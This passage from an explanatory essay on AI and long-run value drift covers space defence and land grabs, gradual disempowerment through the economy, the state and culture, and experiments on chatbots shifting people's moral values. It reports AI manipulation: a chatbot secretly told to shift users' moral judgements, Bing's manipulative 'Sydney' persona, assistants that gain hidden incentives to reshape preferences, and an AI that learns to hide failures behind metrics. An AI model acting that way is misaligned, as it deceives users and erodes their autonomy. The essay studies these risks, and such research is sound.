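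Christiano thinks the assumption roughly holds, with these failures as exceptions, whereas Carlsmith thinks it "may well be false in important ways". They disagree partly about which rivals are likely to appear and partly about how much it would take to stop them.

### Would defence protect slower values?

The locust case is much less alarming if people can easily hold on to what they already have. In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, one reader put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would therefore lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. This estimate assumes that nothing is lost if defence wins and everything is lost if it doesn't.

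In 2026 Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours presented an analysis by Millidge that supports the reader's optimism. Millidge imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations that each control a galaxy, with the galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. A giant laser could destroy a planet within microseconds and without warning. But the attacker would be aiming at where the target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but a settlement that keeps changing course could be almost anywhere by then.

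Missiles could steer towards moving targets, but they travel slower than light. If they travelled at 90% of the speed of light, the defender could have up to 250,000 years of warning, and would only need to nudge each missile off course. Invasion ships would have to brake for thousands of years while the defender could see them. Wiblin concludes that a well-prepared civilisation would be extremely hard to destroy, and that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain. That loss might not deter a locust, but it would still find the defender hard to dislodge.

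The defender has to scatter its people and industry among moving habitats, which wastes some energy. A participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk noted that the most efficient structures might be easy targets, which would make defence take a lot of resources. People today have no such protection because, as Wiblin stresses, humanity lives on a single planet whose orbit is predictable for billions of years. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) argues that current technology gives attackers the advantage in military space operations. It is about the US Space Force, so it has little bearing on wars between galaxies, where distance provides most of the defence. But firms and governments competing on Earth can't count on the defender's advantage that Wiblin describes.

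Even where defenders have the advantage, they can protect only what they have already reached. Wiblin infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so an early land grab lasting a few million years may decide how the universe is divided. This helps locusts if they travel faster. If careful settlers leave home at 90% of the speed of light, and locusts leave 1,000 years later but travel 1% faster, the locusts overtake them after about 100,000 years. By then they are some 91,000 light years out, roughly the width of the Milky Way. Beyond that point the locusts arrive first everywhere, and strong defences help them keep what they settle.

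Carlsmith mentions the optimists' reply that everyone may soon reach nearly the same top speed. If the careful settlers travelled at 99.99% of the speed of light, nobody could be more than 0.01% faster, and a 1,000-year head start would keep them in front for about 10 million years. But reaching that speed takes about 54 times as much energy per kilogram as reaching 90%, and locusts would spend that energy more readily than people who had other uses for it. Careful people may not have the head start either. According to another comment on the talk, a race to launch probes could put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage.

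The estimate of a 20% loss therefore also depends on a guess about the land grab. If locusts took half of what matters even in the 80% of cases where defence wins, the expected loss would be 60%. The reader who made the estimate also gave about a 40% chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The reader treats this as a separate problem because nobody gains resources by it, but it would make the threats Christiano describes far more powerful. Carlsmith, who says he is no expert on the physics, is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence will win. Even the optimistic reader wants serious precautions while the answer is uncertain.

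### The danger in stopping the competition

If some values have a lasting advantage, the obvious remedy is to keep their holders from becoming powerful. Carlsmith's examples include banning the creation of agents with locust-like values and limiting space settlement, reproduction, economic growth, new technology or military power. He compares this with the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

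He worries that people who favour such controls imagine the best version of them but will get a worse one. The result could be totalitarian rule, or a comfortable monopoly that keeps newcomers out and ends experiment and discovery. The controls may also fail, because the authority would have to foresee new rivals, prevent conflict within its own ranks, and keep its officials from coming to love power for its own sake.

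Narrower controls would be less dangerous. One questioner proposed allowing every kind of value except locusts. Carlsmith replied that this would help if the list of dangerous values is short, but that one would have to work through all the other ways the assumption might fail. Another questioner compared his conclusion to the way liberal democracies restrain capitalist competition at particular points. Carlsmith accepted the comparison and admitted that the answer may be the boring one of finding the right mix. A civilisation that restrains itself could also meet one that hasn't and lose to it, though he guesses that life is rare enough for this never to happen.

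Carlsmith still thinks that the best futures would need substantial control over competition, at least for locusts. One reader was more sympathetic to locusts and thought the right level of competition was probably much higher than most people find comfortable. Another argued that strong government in space would matter even if defence always won, because no just war could then free the people of a distant colony that became a tyranny. The last chance to prevent the tyranny might be before the ships left.

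An authority that decides who may launch ships is also a delegate, and people can lose control of it just as they can of an AI manager. It would need weapons and surveillance that no rival could match, which would make it very hard to remove. If its officials then pursued their own goals, the body that people set up to prevent value drift could cause it, perhaps faster than locusts could have.

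## How institutions stop serving people whose work they do not need

People already delegate to governments they can't easily dismiss, yet many governments serve their citizens tolerably well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is largely because governments, like markets and cultures, can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI systems do the work instead, governments and companies lose much of their reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as these depend less on people, even though no AI system ever seizes power.

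### Why institutions serve people now

People influence institutions explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting companies, donating to causes and refusing jobs in industries they dislike. The rest of their influence is implicit and comes from institutions' need for human labour and thought.

Voters have explicit influence over a public hospital because they can replace the politicians who fund it. The hospital also needs nurses, who would object or resign if managers told them to neglect patients. This restrains the managers even if nobody votes on the matter. If machines did the nursing, managers could give that order without resistance, unless the makers had trained the machines to refuse.

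The argument of Kulveit and colleagues has six steps:

1. The economy, states and culture currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People's explicit and implicit influence keeps them doing so.
3. As AI replaces human work, implicit influence shrinks, and explicit influence weakens with it.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, such as making products addictive, and AI will be better at earning those rewards.
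5. The economy, states and culture affect one another, so failure in one makes failure in the others more likely.
6. If they all stop serving people, humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed itself.

Explicit influence would weaken too. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works because customers have wages to withhold. An election works partly because officials and soldiers will carry out the result and a ruler who ignored it would face unrest. All of these lose force when the institution can manage without the people involved.

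| | Explicit influence | Why it needs people | What AI could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Purchases, strikes, boycotts | Workers make the goods and spend their wages on them | Labour, then decisions about hiring, investing and buying |
| State | Elections, protests, public consultations | Citizens pay taxes and serve as soldiers, police and officials | Taxes on wages, security forces, administration, the drafting of laws |
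| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Ideas survive only if people hold them and pass them on | Writers, editors and companions, and eventually audiences |

Every modern economy and state has relied on human work. Kulveit and colleagues say this makes it easy to overlook the implicit influence people have through their work. It also means nobody has measured how much of people's influence depends on their work being needed.

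### The economy

In today's economy, people mostly make things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures from 2024 that put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP and pay for work at about 60%. People can buy coffee because they earn wages, and farmers, shippers and baristas don't have to care about the person who drinks it, because they supply it to earn wages too.

Economists disagree about whether AI would eliminate wages, but Kulveit and colleagues also consider who makes the decisions. Firms already use software to help choose staff and suppliers and to recommend products. A firm that insists on human approval for every investment may lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for human staff, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Expectations can speed up the change. If students think AI will soon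 translate better than they can, fewer will train as translators, which gives firms another reason to use AI.

Rising wages would not show that people were safe. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over every task.

A company that sells something most people disapprove of may have to pay more for worse staff. AI labour would also remove this penalty on harmful businesses, unless developers refused to supply it.

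People may lose influence over their work while they still have jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI. If the assistants distort their users' judgement and the teams still win because they are faster, important work will drift away from human values. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations the researchers analysed showed severe potential for such distortion.

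### The state

States have long needed their citizens' money, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to share power. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues add that such investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

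AI could reduce the state's need for people in its security forces as well as in the economy. Human soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated forces remove both restraints. Better surveillance could also let a government stop protests before they grow, so citizens might lose revolt as a last resort.

Officials also use judgement when they apply the law. A loan officer at a public bank might give a farmer more time after a bad harvest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of possible harms from AI, argues that when organisations delegate hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or legal decisions to AI, people lose the staff who used to exercise judgement on their behalf. Human judgement can also be corrupt or prejudiced, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that an automated state might have less crime, less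 petty corruption and better services. But they worry that citizens would no longer be able to understand or change what the state did, even if elections continued.

### Evidence from states that live on oil

Political scientists already study governments that don't depend much on their citizens' work. A rentier state, for example, gets most of its income from a source such as oil rather than from taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens who pay little tax participate less in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

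Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, also compare these states with a future in which governments live on taxes from AI. They use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much taxed work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when labour earns 60% of income, 17% when it earns 20%, and 5% when it earns 5%.

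A government in that position would have to tax something else. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the units of text AI companies bill by, and want governments to pass it while they still have reason to care about citizens. Such a tax could replace the lost revenue, but it would not make the government need its citizens' work again. Taxing what people buy might not help either, because if most people lived on state payments, the government would be taxing money it had just handed out.

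The evidence on oil states partly supports the comparison. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* examined whether the link between oil and weaker democracy held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, and tested three explanations, including a "rentier effect". *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) later combined the results of many studies and found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic. The link is more than trivial, but it varies considerably between regions and institutions. It may depend more on a country's wider economic and political institutions than on whether the country was previously a democracy.

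There are clear exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, found that a huge oil discovery has not fundamentally changed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts, though production began only in 2019. Oil and mining income seems to weaken governments' ability to raise other taxes, but not where institutions firmly constrain the executive.

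The data have problems too. *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* points out that most studies assume that oil produces large rents for the state but don't measure them. Many studies also drop countries with missing figures. Authoritarian governments are more likely to leave gaps, so the samples lean towards democracies.

Even a firm result about oil would apply only roughly to AI. Oil-rich rulers still need people to staff the police, the army and the ministries, while a state run by AI could depend on its citizens far less. But the countries that automate first will probably include rich democracies with established courts, parties and newspapers. Ahmadov's findings give some reason to hope that such institutions would help, but no oil state shows what happens to these institutions when a government needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour.

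### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as things that spread from person to person and compete for attention. They can spread by helping people, as a good recipe does, or by exploiting a weakness, as a chain letter does. Until now, they have all needed living people to carry them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their communities fail. This limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be.

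If AI systems write the stories, choose who sees them and eventually become much of the audience, ideas could spread even if they do nothing to keep people alive or well. Ideas that AI systems can easily process and pass on would have an advantage. Cultural change could also speed up. Websites already test different versions of a page to see which one holds people's attention, and AI could run the same kind of test on political slogans or conspiracy theories. Societies usually take years to learn to resist a new kind of manipulation, as they did with spam, and faster change would give them less time to adapt.

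In an early case from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotional and manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour even in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because AI systems reproduced it easily.

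It is harder to tell when a culture has stopped serving people than when an economy has, because people get many of their wants from their culture. Many past societies, for example, would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If AI changed people's wants and then satisfied them, everyone might report being content. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one can still ask how a culture affects people's welfare. We can identify harm this way when a culture makes people ill or isolated, but this doesn't establish whether a comfortable population has lost something it once valued.

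### How failure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let the three systems correct each other can also do harm. The state can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain the state, but the tobacco industry used its wealth for decades to influence both public policy and attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have a financial interest in opposing some regulation, and that interest will grow with their profits.

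Fixing one system can also make people more dependent on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes its owners and pays everyone an income, much as Trammell and Patel propose with their tax on capital. People can then buy what they need, but the government controls their income and no longer needs their taxes, which gives officials leverage over them.

If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. If voters get more direct control over the state, so does anyone who can manipulate them. And if a country restrains its use of AI to protect its citizens, it may fall behind countries that don't, so the most powerful states could end up being those whose people have the least say.

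None of this shows that the bad effects must prevail. After a long delay, many governments restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places. The tobacco case fits the claim that misbehaviour in one system can spread to others, but it also shows that people can push back while they still have votes and officials who will act on them.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Institutions can also drift because it is easier to build one that pursues a goal people can check, just as it is easier to train an AI on such a goal. Christiano counts this among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Suppose one hospital chain tries to perform as many operations as possible and another tries to keep people healthy. The first can count its operations every day and reward its surgeons for them, while the second may wait decades to learn whether it succeeded. The first may therefore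 grow faster, even if patients would prefer the second.

In his earlier essay on how AI could fail, Christiano gave the example of a police force that tries to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. The best way to do this is at first to prevent crime, but later it may be to hide failures and discourage people from complaining.

This problem is probably milder for institutions staffed by people than for AI. Police officers know what safety means, live in the towns they police and may object when the figures become fraudulent. An AI system that learned only from the complaint figures might have no other information about what its job was for. Institutions have also pursued crude measures for centuries without escaping human influence altogether. Both reasons depend on human staff, so they weaken as AI replaces the officers.

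In the discussion of his essay, Christiano also raised the concern that even if researchers learn how to align AI, some people may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems like a good idea at the time. Whatever values that system pursues would then gain a larger share of influence. People could make the same mistake with an institution, for example by leaving a fortune to a foundation that can only be judged by how much it grows.

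### Observed links and conjectured ones

As Sienicki and Sienicki insist, each step needs its own evidence, and for gradual disempowerment that evidence varies a great deal.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Organisations hand decisions to AI | Already happening, for example in hiring and product recommendations |
| Wealthy industries bend law and opinion | Observed many times without AI, as with tobacco |
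| AI lowers labour's share of income for good | Disputed; economists disagree even about the trend before AI |
| Governments that need citizens' taxes less give them less say | Some support from oil states, with exceptions and poor data |
| AI-made culture feeds back into later AI | Observed on a small scale, as with Sydney |
| Institutions neglect people once AI does their work | Conjecture, since nobody has seen such an institution |
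| People can't regain the influence they lost | Conjecture |

The conjectures matter most for value drift. If people lost influence but could regain it, the shift in resources might last only a few years. Critics of the argument have focused on this point, and one supporter has tried to strengthen it.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out much of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He says this of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In both, he says, feedback between parts of society only makes matters worse, and people are mostly passive.

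Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. A forecast that AI will make people powerless could instead prevent that outcome by provoking laws and strikes. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people cause by expecting a technological turning point, possibly before the technology exists.

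Jedlička gives examples of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička thinks that skilled professionals displaced by AI may organise better than earlier workers did. People whose jobs depend on AI companies would oppose them, and perhaps so would people who have grown attached to AI companions. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States and the Chinese government keeps tighter control over AI. The process could therefore take different paths, reverse or change suddenly.

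This weakens the claim that the loss would be smooth and global more than the claim that it could happen at all. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct impact, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. Some of his mechanisms could help make a loss permanent. Early choices can be hard to undo, as when an 1846 law settled which railway gauge Britain would use. A government that builds its tax, welfare and court systems around one company's AI may find that choice just as hard to undo.

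Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape law and opinion, and states to use AI to suppress unrest. They also expect competition to punish countries that hold back, so differences between countries might not protect people for long. Strikes and mutinies work best while employers and armies still need people, but at that stage many people may still be getting richer and see little reason to strike. Jedlička's point about expectations matters because people who foresee the loss could act before they feel it, though he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

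### Whether people could recover what they lost

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) suggests that the loss might be permanent because of policy myopia, the tendency to attend to visible crises instead of slower but larger dangers. "Post-AGI" refers to a time when AI can do most intellectual work.

Suppose an AI system chooses which problems a ministry's officials see, and ranks those problems by how much attention they attract. Floods then take priority over the maintenance that would have prevented them. Under pressure to respond quickly, officials start to see careful discussion as a delay and leave more decisions to AI. Experts in prevention resign or move to emergency work. Eventually nobody in the ministry knows enough to challenge the AI's recommendations, although ministers keep the legal right to reject them.

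Sahoo expresses the loss of skill in an equation:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

C is people's capacity to question and change AI decisions, D is the fraction of decisions they delegate, and U is 1 if their remaining skill goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo bases the two rates on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and lost skills. If officials delegate everything and never use their skills, capacity falls by 17% a year, leaving about 6% after 15 years. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years with slower rates of loss and 8 to 12 with faster ones.

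Sahoo takes the existence of such a point in all three cases as a sign of robustness. But the equation guarantees continual decline, because capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Even if officials delegated only a tenth of their decisions and kept practising, capacity would halve in about 86 years.

The result changes if institutions can train new experts. Suppose training restores a fraction r of the missing capacity each year, which adds r × (1 − C) to the equation. With full delegation and no use of existing skills, capacity then settles at r / (r + 0.17), which is about 23% if r is 5% and 50% if r is 17%. Whether people could recover therefore depends on how much institutions would spend on training, which the equation does not include.

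Sahoo argues that institutions would spend too little on rebuilding expertise, because it competes for money with emergencies and with AI that already does the work better. That is plausible for a ministry under pressure to cut costs, but it isn't inevitable. Regulators require airline pilots to practise regularly for engine failures that most of them will never face. Sahoo similarly proposes protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate over some important decisions even if AI would be quicker.

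Sahoo's historical test adds little. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. Sahoo also puts the 2007 figure at about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year and $150 billion is less than 6% of that. Even correct figures would show that governments neglect prevention, but not that delegating to AI destroys their ability to recover.

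Sahoo's last mechanism concerns values more directly. If a government builds its 2026 priorities into AI systems that nobody can later revise, those systems may still be pursuing them in 2050, after citizens have changed their minds. A founder who wants her fortune to serve the same cause forever might welcome that permanence. But if citizens had come to care about animal welfare, for example, and the original instructions ignored it, public money would still serve values they had abandoned.

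## How AI use changes what people value

If an AI does whatever its principal wants, anyone who changes what the principal wants also changes what the AI does. Suppose a woman's AI manages her savings and gives a tenth of the income to a wildlife charity. Over a few months, a chatbot that works for someone else persuades her that wild animals don't matter, and her AI stops the donations. The AI is as aligned with her as before, and she still controls it, but it now manages her money according to different values.

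Christiano lists persuasion twice among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. A rival who can't break into a well-defended AI may be able to persuade its owner instead. The owner could protect herself by hearing only what her own AI had checked, but few people would want to live like that, and the AI would have great power over her opinions.

Some values are also easier to argue for than others, so copying a rival's strategy doesn't help much. Two sides can hire equally good persuaders and one will still win more converts. Suppose half the population holds value A and half holds value B, and each year 2% of B's supporters change sides, compared with 1% of A's. After 30 years, 60% of people hold A, and that share eventually settles at two thirds. People may be glad of this if the arguments for A are better, but they may not be if A is merely simpler or more flattering.

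An assistant might influence its user even if no rival is involved. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) repeats an earlier warning that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make people's preferences more predictable. For example, an assistant rewarded when its user accepts its restaurant suggestions will earn more reward if she comes to like only the places it has information about.

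AI can change people's opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Values are thought to be more stable than opinions, and two experiments from 2026 tested whether AI can change them too.

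### Five minutes about right and wrong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and excluded one with incomplete data. The other 53 each rated eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

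For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act with secret instructions to change the participant's rating. It tried to lower initial ratings above 5 by asking about motives and pressures, and to raise those below 5 by asking about harm and duties. The other four acts served as the control, and for these the chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts again.

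| What the chatbot did | First rating | Straight after the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Researchers often express such changes as Cohen's *d*, which divides a change by the usual spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For leniency, *d* was 0.83 straight after the chat and 1.05 two weeks later. For strictness, it was 1.58 straight after the chat and above 2 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened over time, but the ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those straight after the chat.

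The immediate shift looks solid, since the control ratings hardly moved. The lasting shift is less certain. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and ratings far from the middle tend to move back towards it when people repeat them. To check for this, Teng and colleagues separated the control acts that people had first rated above 5 from those first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings moved during the five minutes, but the higher group's fell significantly over the next two weeks, while the ratings of people the chatbot had persuaded did not change. The gap between the higher control ratings and the persuaded ratings therefore narrowed, so some of the change towards leniency would probably have happened without persuasion.

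The design also leaves open whether a chatbot could push people towards extreme views. Discussing an act for five minutes might make anyone more moderate, whatever the chatbot's aim, and comparison with a control conversation about cats can't rule that out.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more likeable or convincing than the other one, and Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of its influence. This evidence is indirect, because they don't report asking participants whether they had noticed. The chatbot had a weak and inconsistent influence on how much punishment participants said each person they judged deserved. Someone may come to judge the manager less harshly and still want him to lose his job. That matters for value drift, which depends on what people do with their resources as well as on what they think.

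### Ten minutes with a neutral adviser

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether an assistant shifts people's values when nobody has told it to, since most assistants have no secret instructions to change anyone's morals. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50 and registered their plan in advance.

Each participant read three real dilemmas from people seeking advice online, such as whether to take a better job in another city or stay where a partner wanted to live. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then answered 19 questions about their own values. In the second round only, three of the four groups first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The control group instead read a fixed AI-written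 text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

Rahman and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to personal goals compared with social ones:

personal focus = (4 × O + 3 × S) / 7 − (5 × C + 5 × T) / 10

O stands for openness to change, S for self-enhancement (such as success and power), C for conservation (such as security and tradition) and T for self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature). Each multiplier is the number of questions on that group of values. Answers ran from 1 to 6, and the researchers subtracted each person's average from their answers, so the score shows which values that person puts first.

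Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after talking with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.37). Nearly all of the increase came from self-enhancement. People gave more weight to success but cared about others roughly as much as before.

In the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the differences from the control group shrank to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant. The groups that had talked with an AI still scored slightly higher than at the start, but so did the control group.

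Rahman and colleagues don't know what in the conversations caused the shift. Talking with the AI took almost four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time to think may explain part of it. All three models produced shifts in the same direction. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that such models reflect the values of rich Western countries. People who rated the AI more highly did not shift more.

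A shift that lasts only minutes can still matter if someone makes a lasting decision during it. A man who talks through his will with an assistant and signs it the same afternoon may leave more to his own business and less to his sister than he would have the next morning. Rahman and colleagues point out that an AI that learns its user's values through conversation may record priorities that the conversation itself made more prominent. They suggest measuring values before the conversation, or again after a delay.

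### Why one effect lasted and the other faded

The two experiments differed in several ways at once. In Hong Kong, the chatbot argued about one act, and two weeks later participants rated the same act again. Participants who remembered a good excuse for the manager, or just their last answer, could repeat it. In the American experiment, the AI had no conclusion to promote, and the third questionnaire used new questions after a new dilemma, so nothing about the job offer would have helped anyone answer it.

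Rahman and colleagues attribute the fading to changes in what people have in mind. Talking about a career makes success seem important to people for a while, but the effect weakens as they think about other things. People's broader ranking of values usually takes years to change. The researchers think how long an AI's influence lasts depends on what it changes and how the conversation changes it.

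Earlier research suggests that even broad values can shift for weeks when an exercise targets them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise in which people convinced themselves of the importance of caring for others, with effects still detectable four weeks later. To settle the question, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving the broad questionnaire to people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot and repeating it two weeks later. Nobody has yet done this.

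### What people ask of a real assistant

Experiments show how a chatbot can affect volunteers in a set task, but Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

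A transcript seldom shows someone's authentic values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for harm. For value judgements, they looked for users who handed moral decisions over to the assistant. Occasionally asking for its opinion counted as mild, regularly asking questions such as whether one is a good person as moderate, and trusting only the AI's moral guidance as severe. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

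Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. In typical cases involving values, users asked whether they were in the wrong, the assistant called their partner toxic or manipulative, and the users rarely disagreed.

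Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions that did not fit their values in 0.018%. They found no distorted value judgements in this sample, but this is weak reassurance. They could detect one only if the user recognised it within the same conversation, for example by expressing regret, and someone whose values had changed completely would not regret it. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that people judge a cultural change by preferences that the change itself has shaped.

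In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. People seem to give lower ratings when they notice the harm. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often regret, of having acted or made judgments against their values, but above average when users had come to believe something false.

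People say something different when asked what they want. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. No other trait attracted more opposition. The two groups were different people, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But people may like influence that feels like agreement, even if they would reject it if they recognised it. A company that trains its AI on their ratings could then reward that influence.

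Sharma and colleagues tested part of this worry with a preference model, which scores an AI's answers by how much people tend to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the model to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. This barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, so ordinary training may not strongly encourage such behaviour, but it doesn't reliably remove it either.

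Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have begun to leave ratings. The study covers only one company's assistant, and because the researchers analyzed each conversation separately, they can't tell whether any individual's values changed over months.

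### An assistant that remembers an earlier you

An assistant might also keep a person from changing. Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. Their model tracks V, the user's values; M, the assistant's record of those values; and E, the values that would serve her best in current social conditions. Each of these is a list of 60 numbers, but one number is enough to show how the rules work. At every step:

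new M = M + λ × (V − M)

new V = V + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V) + influence of friends + small random changes

Here λ is how fast the assistant updates its record, α is how strongly it pulls the user towards that record, and w is how fast she adapts through experience. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures influence, so a high α doesn't mean the AI is aligned in Christiano's sense.

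Suppose V and M both start at 0, and a sudden change in society moves E to 1. With the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), and leaving out friends and chance, a user without an assistant moves 90% of the way to E in about 45 steps. With an assistant she needs about 98, because its record of her old values slows the change.

Under steady change, the user never catches up. Let E move by v at each step. Once everything settles, V and M must move by v as well. The assistant's record moves that fast only if it trails the user by v/λ, so it pulls her back by α × v/λ at each step. To keep moving, she needs enough pull from experience to overcome this and still advance by v:

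w × gap = v + α × v/λ, which gives gap = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's learning speed (λ) | User trails circumstances by | Assistant trails user by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 20 steps | – |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 10 steps |

An assistant with a strong pull can therefore hold its user back three times as far as one with a weak pull, even though its record of her seems equally accurate. She has no reason to stop using it because she and the assistant agree. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides how out of date the assistant's record is.

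Institutions that follow public opinion can make the delay worse. If they adapt to people's values as fast as people adapt to circumstances, and α equals λ, society as a whole changes at a third of the speed of the outside pressure, compared with half the speed of that pressure without assistants.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant weaken its pull and update its record faster whenever the user's values no longer suit the times. But someone then has to decide which values do. A person who opposed slavery in a slave-owning society would count as badly adapted in this model, and the remedy would weaken her convictions. The researchers say they make no ethical prescriptions, and they accept that resisting society can be a moral duty.

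Nobody has measured α or λ for real people, so the simulation shows what would follow from such a pull but not how strong it is. In the basic model, the assistant also pulls people only towards their own past. In an extended version, developers build their own values into every assistant, and communities grow more alike even if they have little contact with each other.

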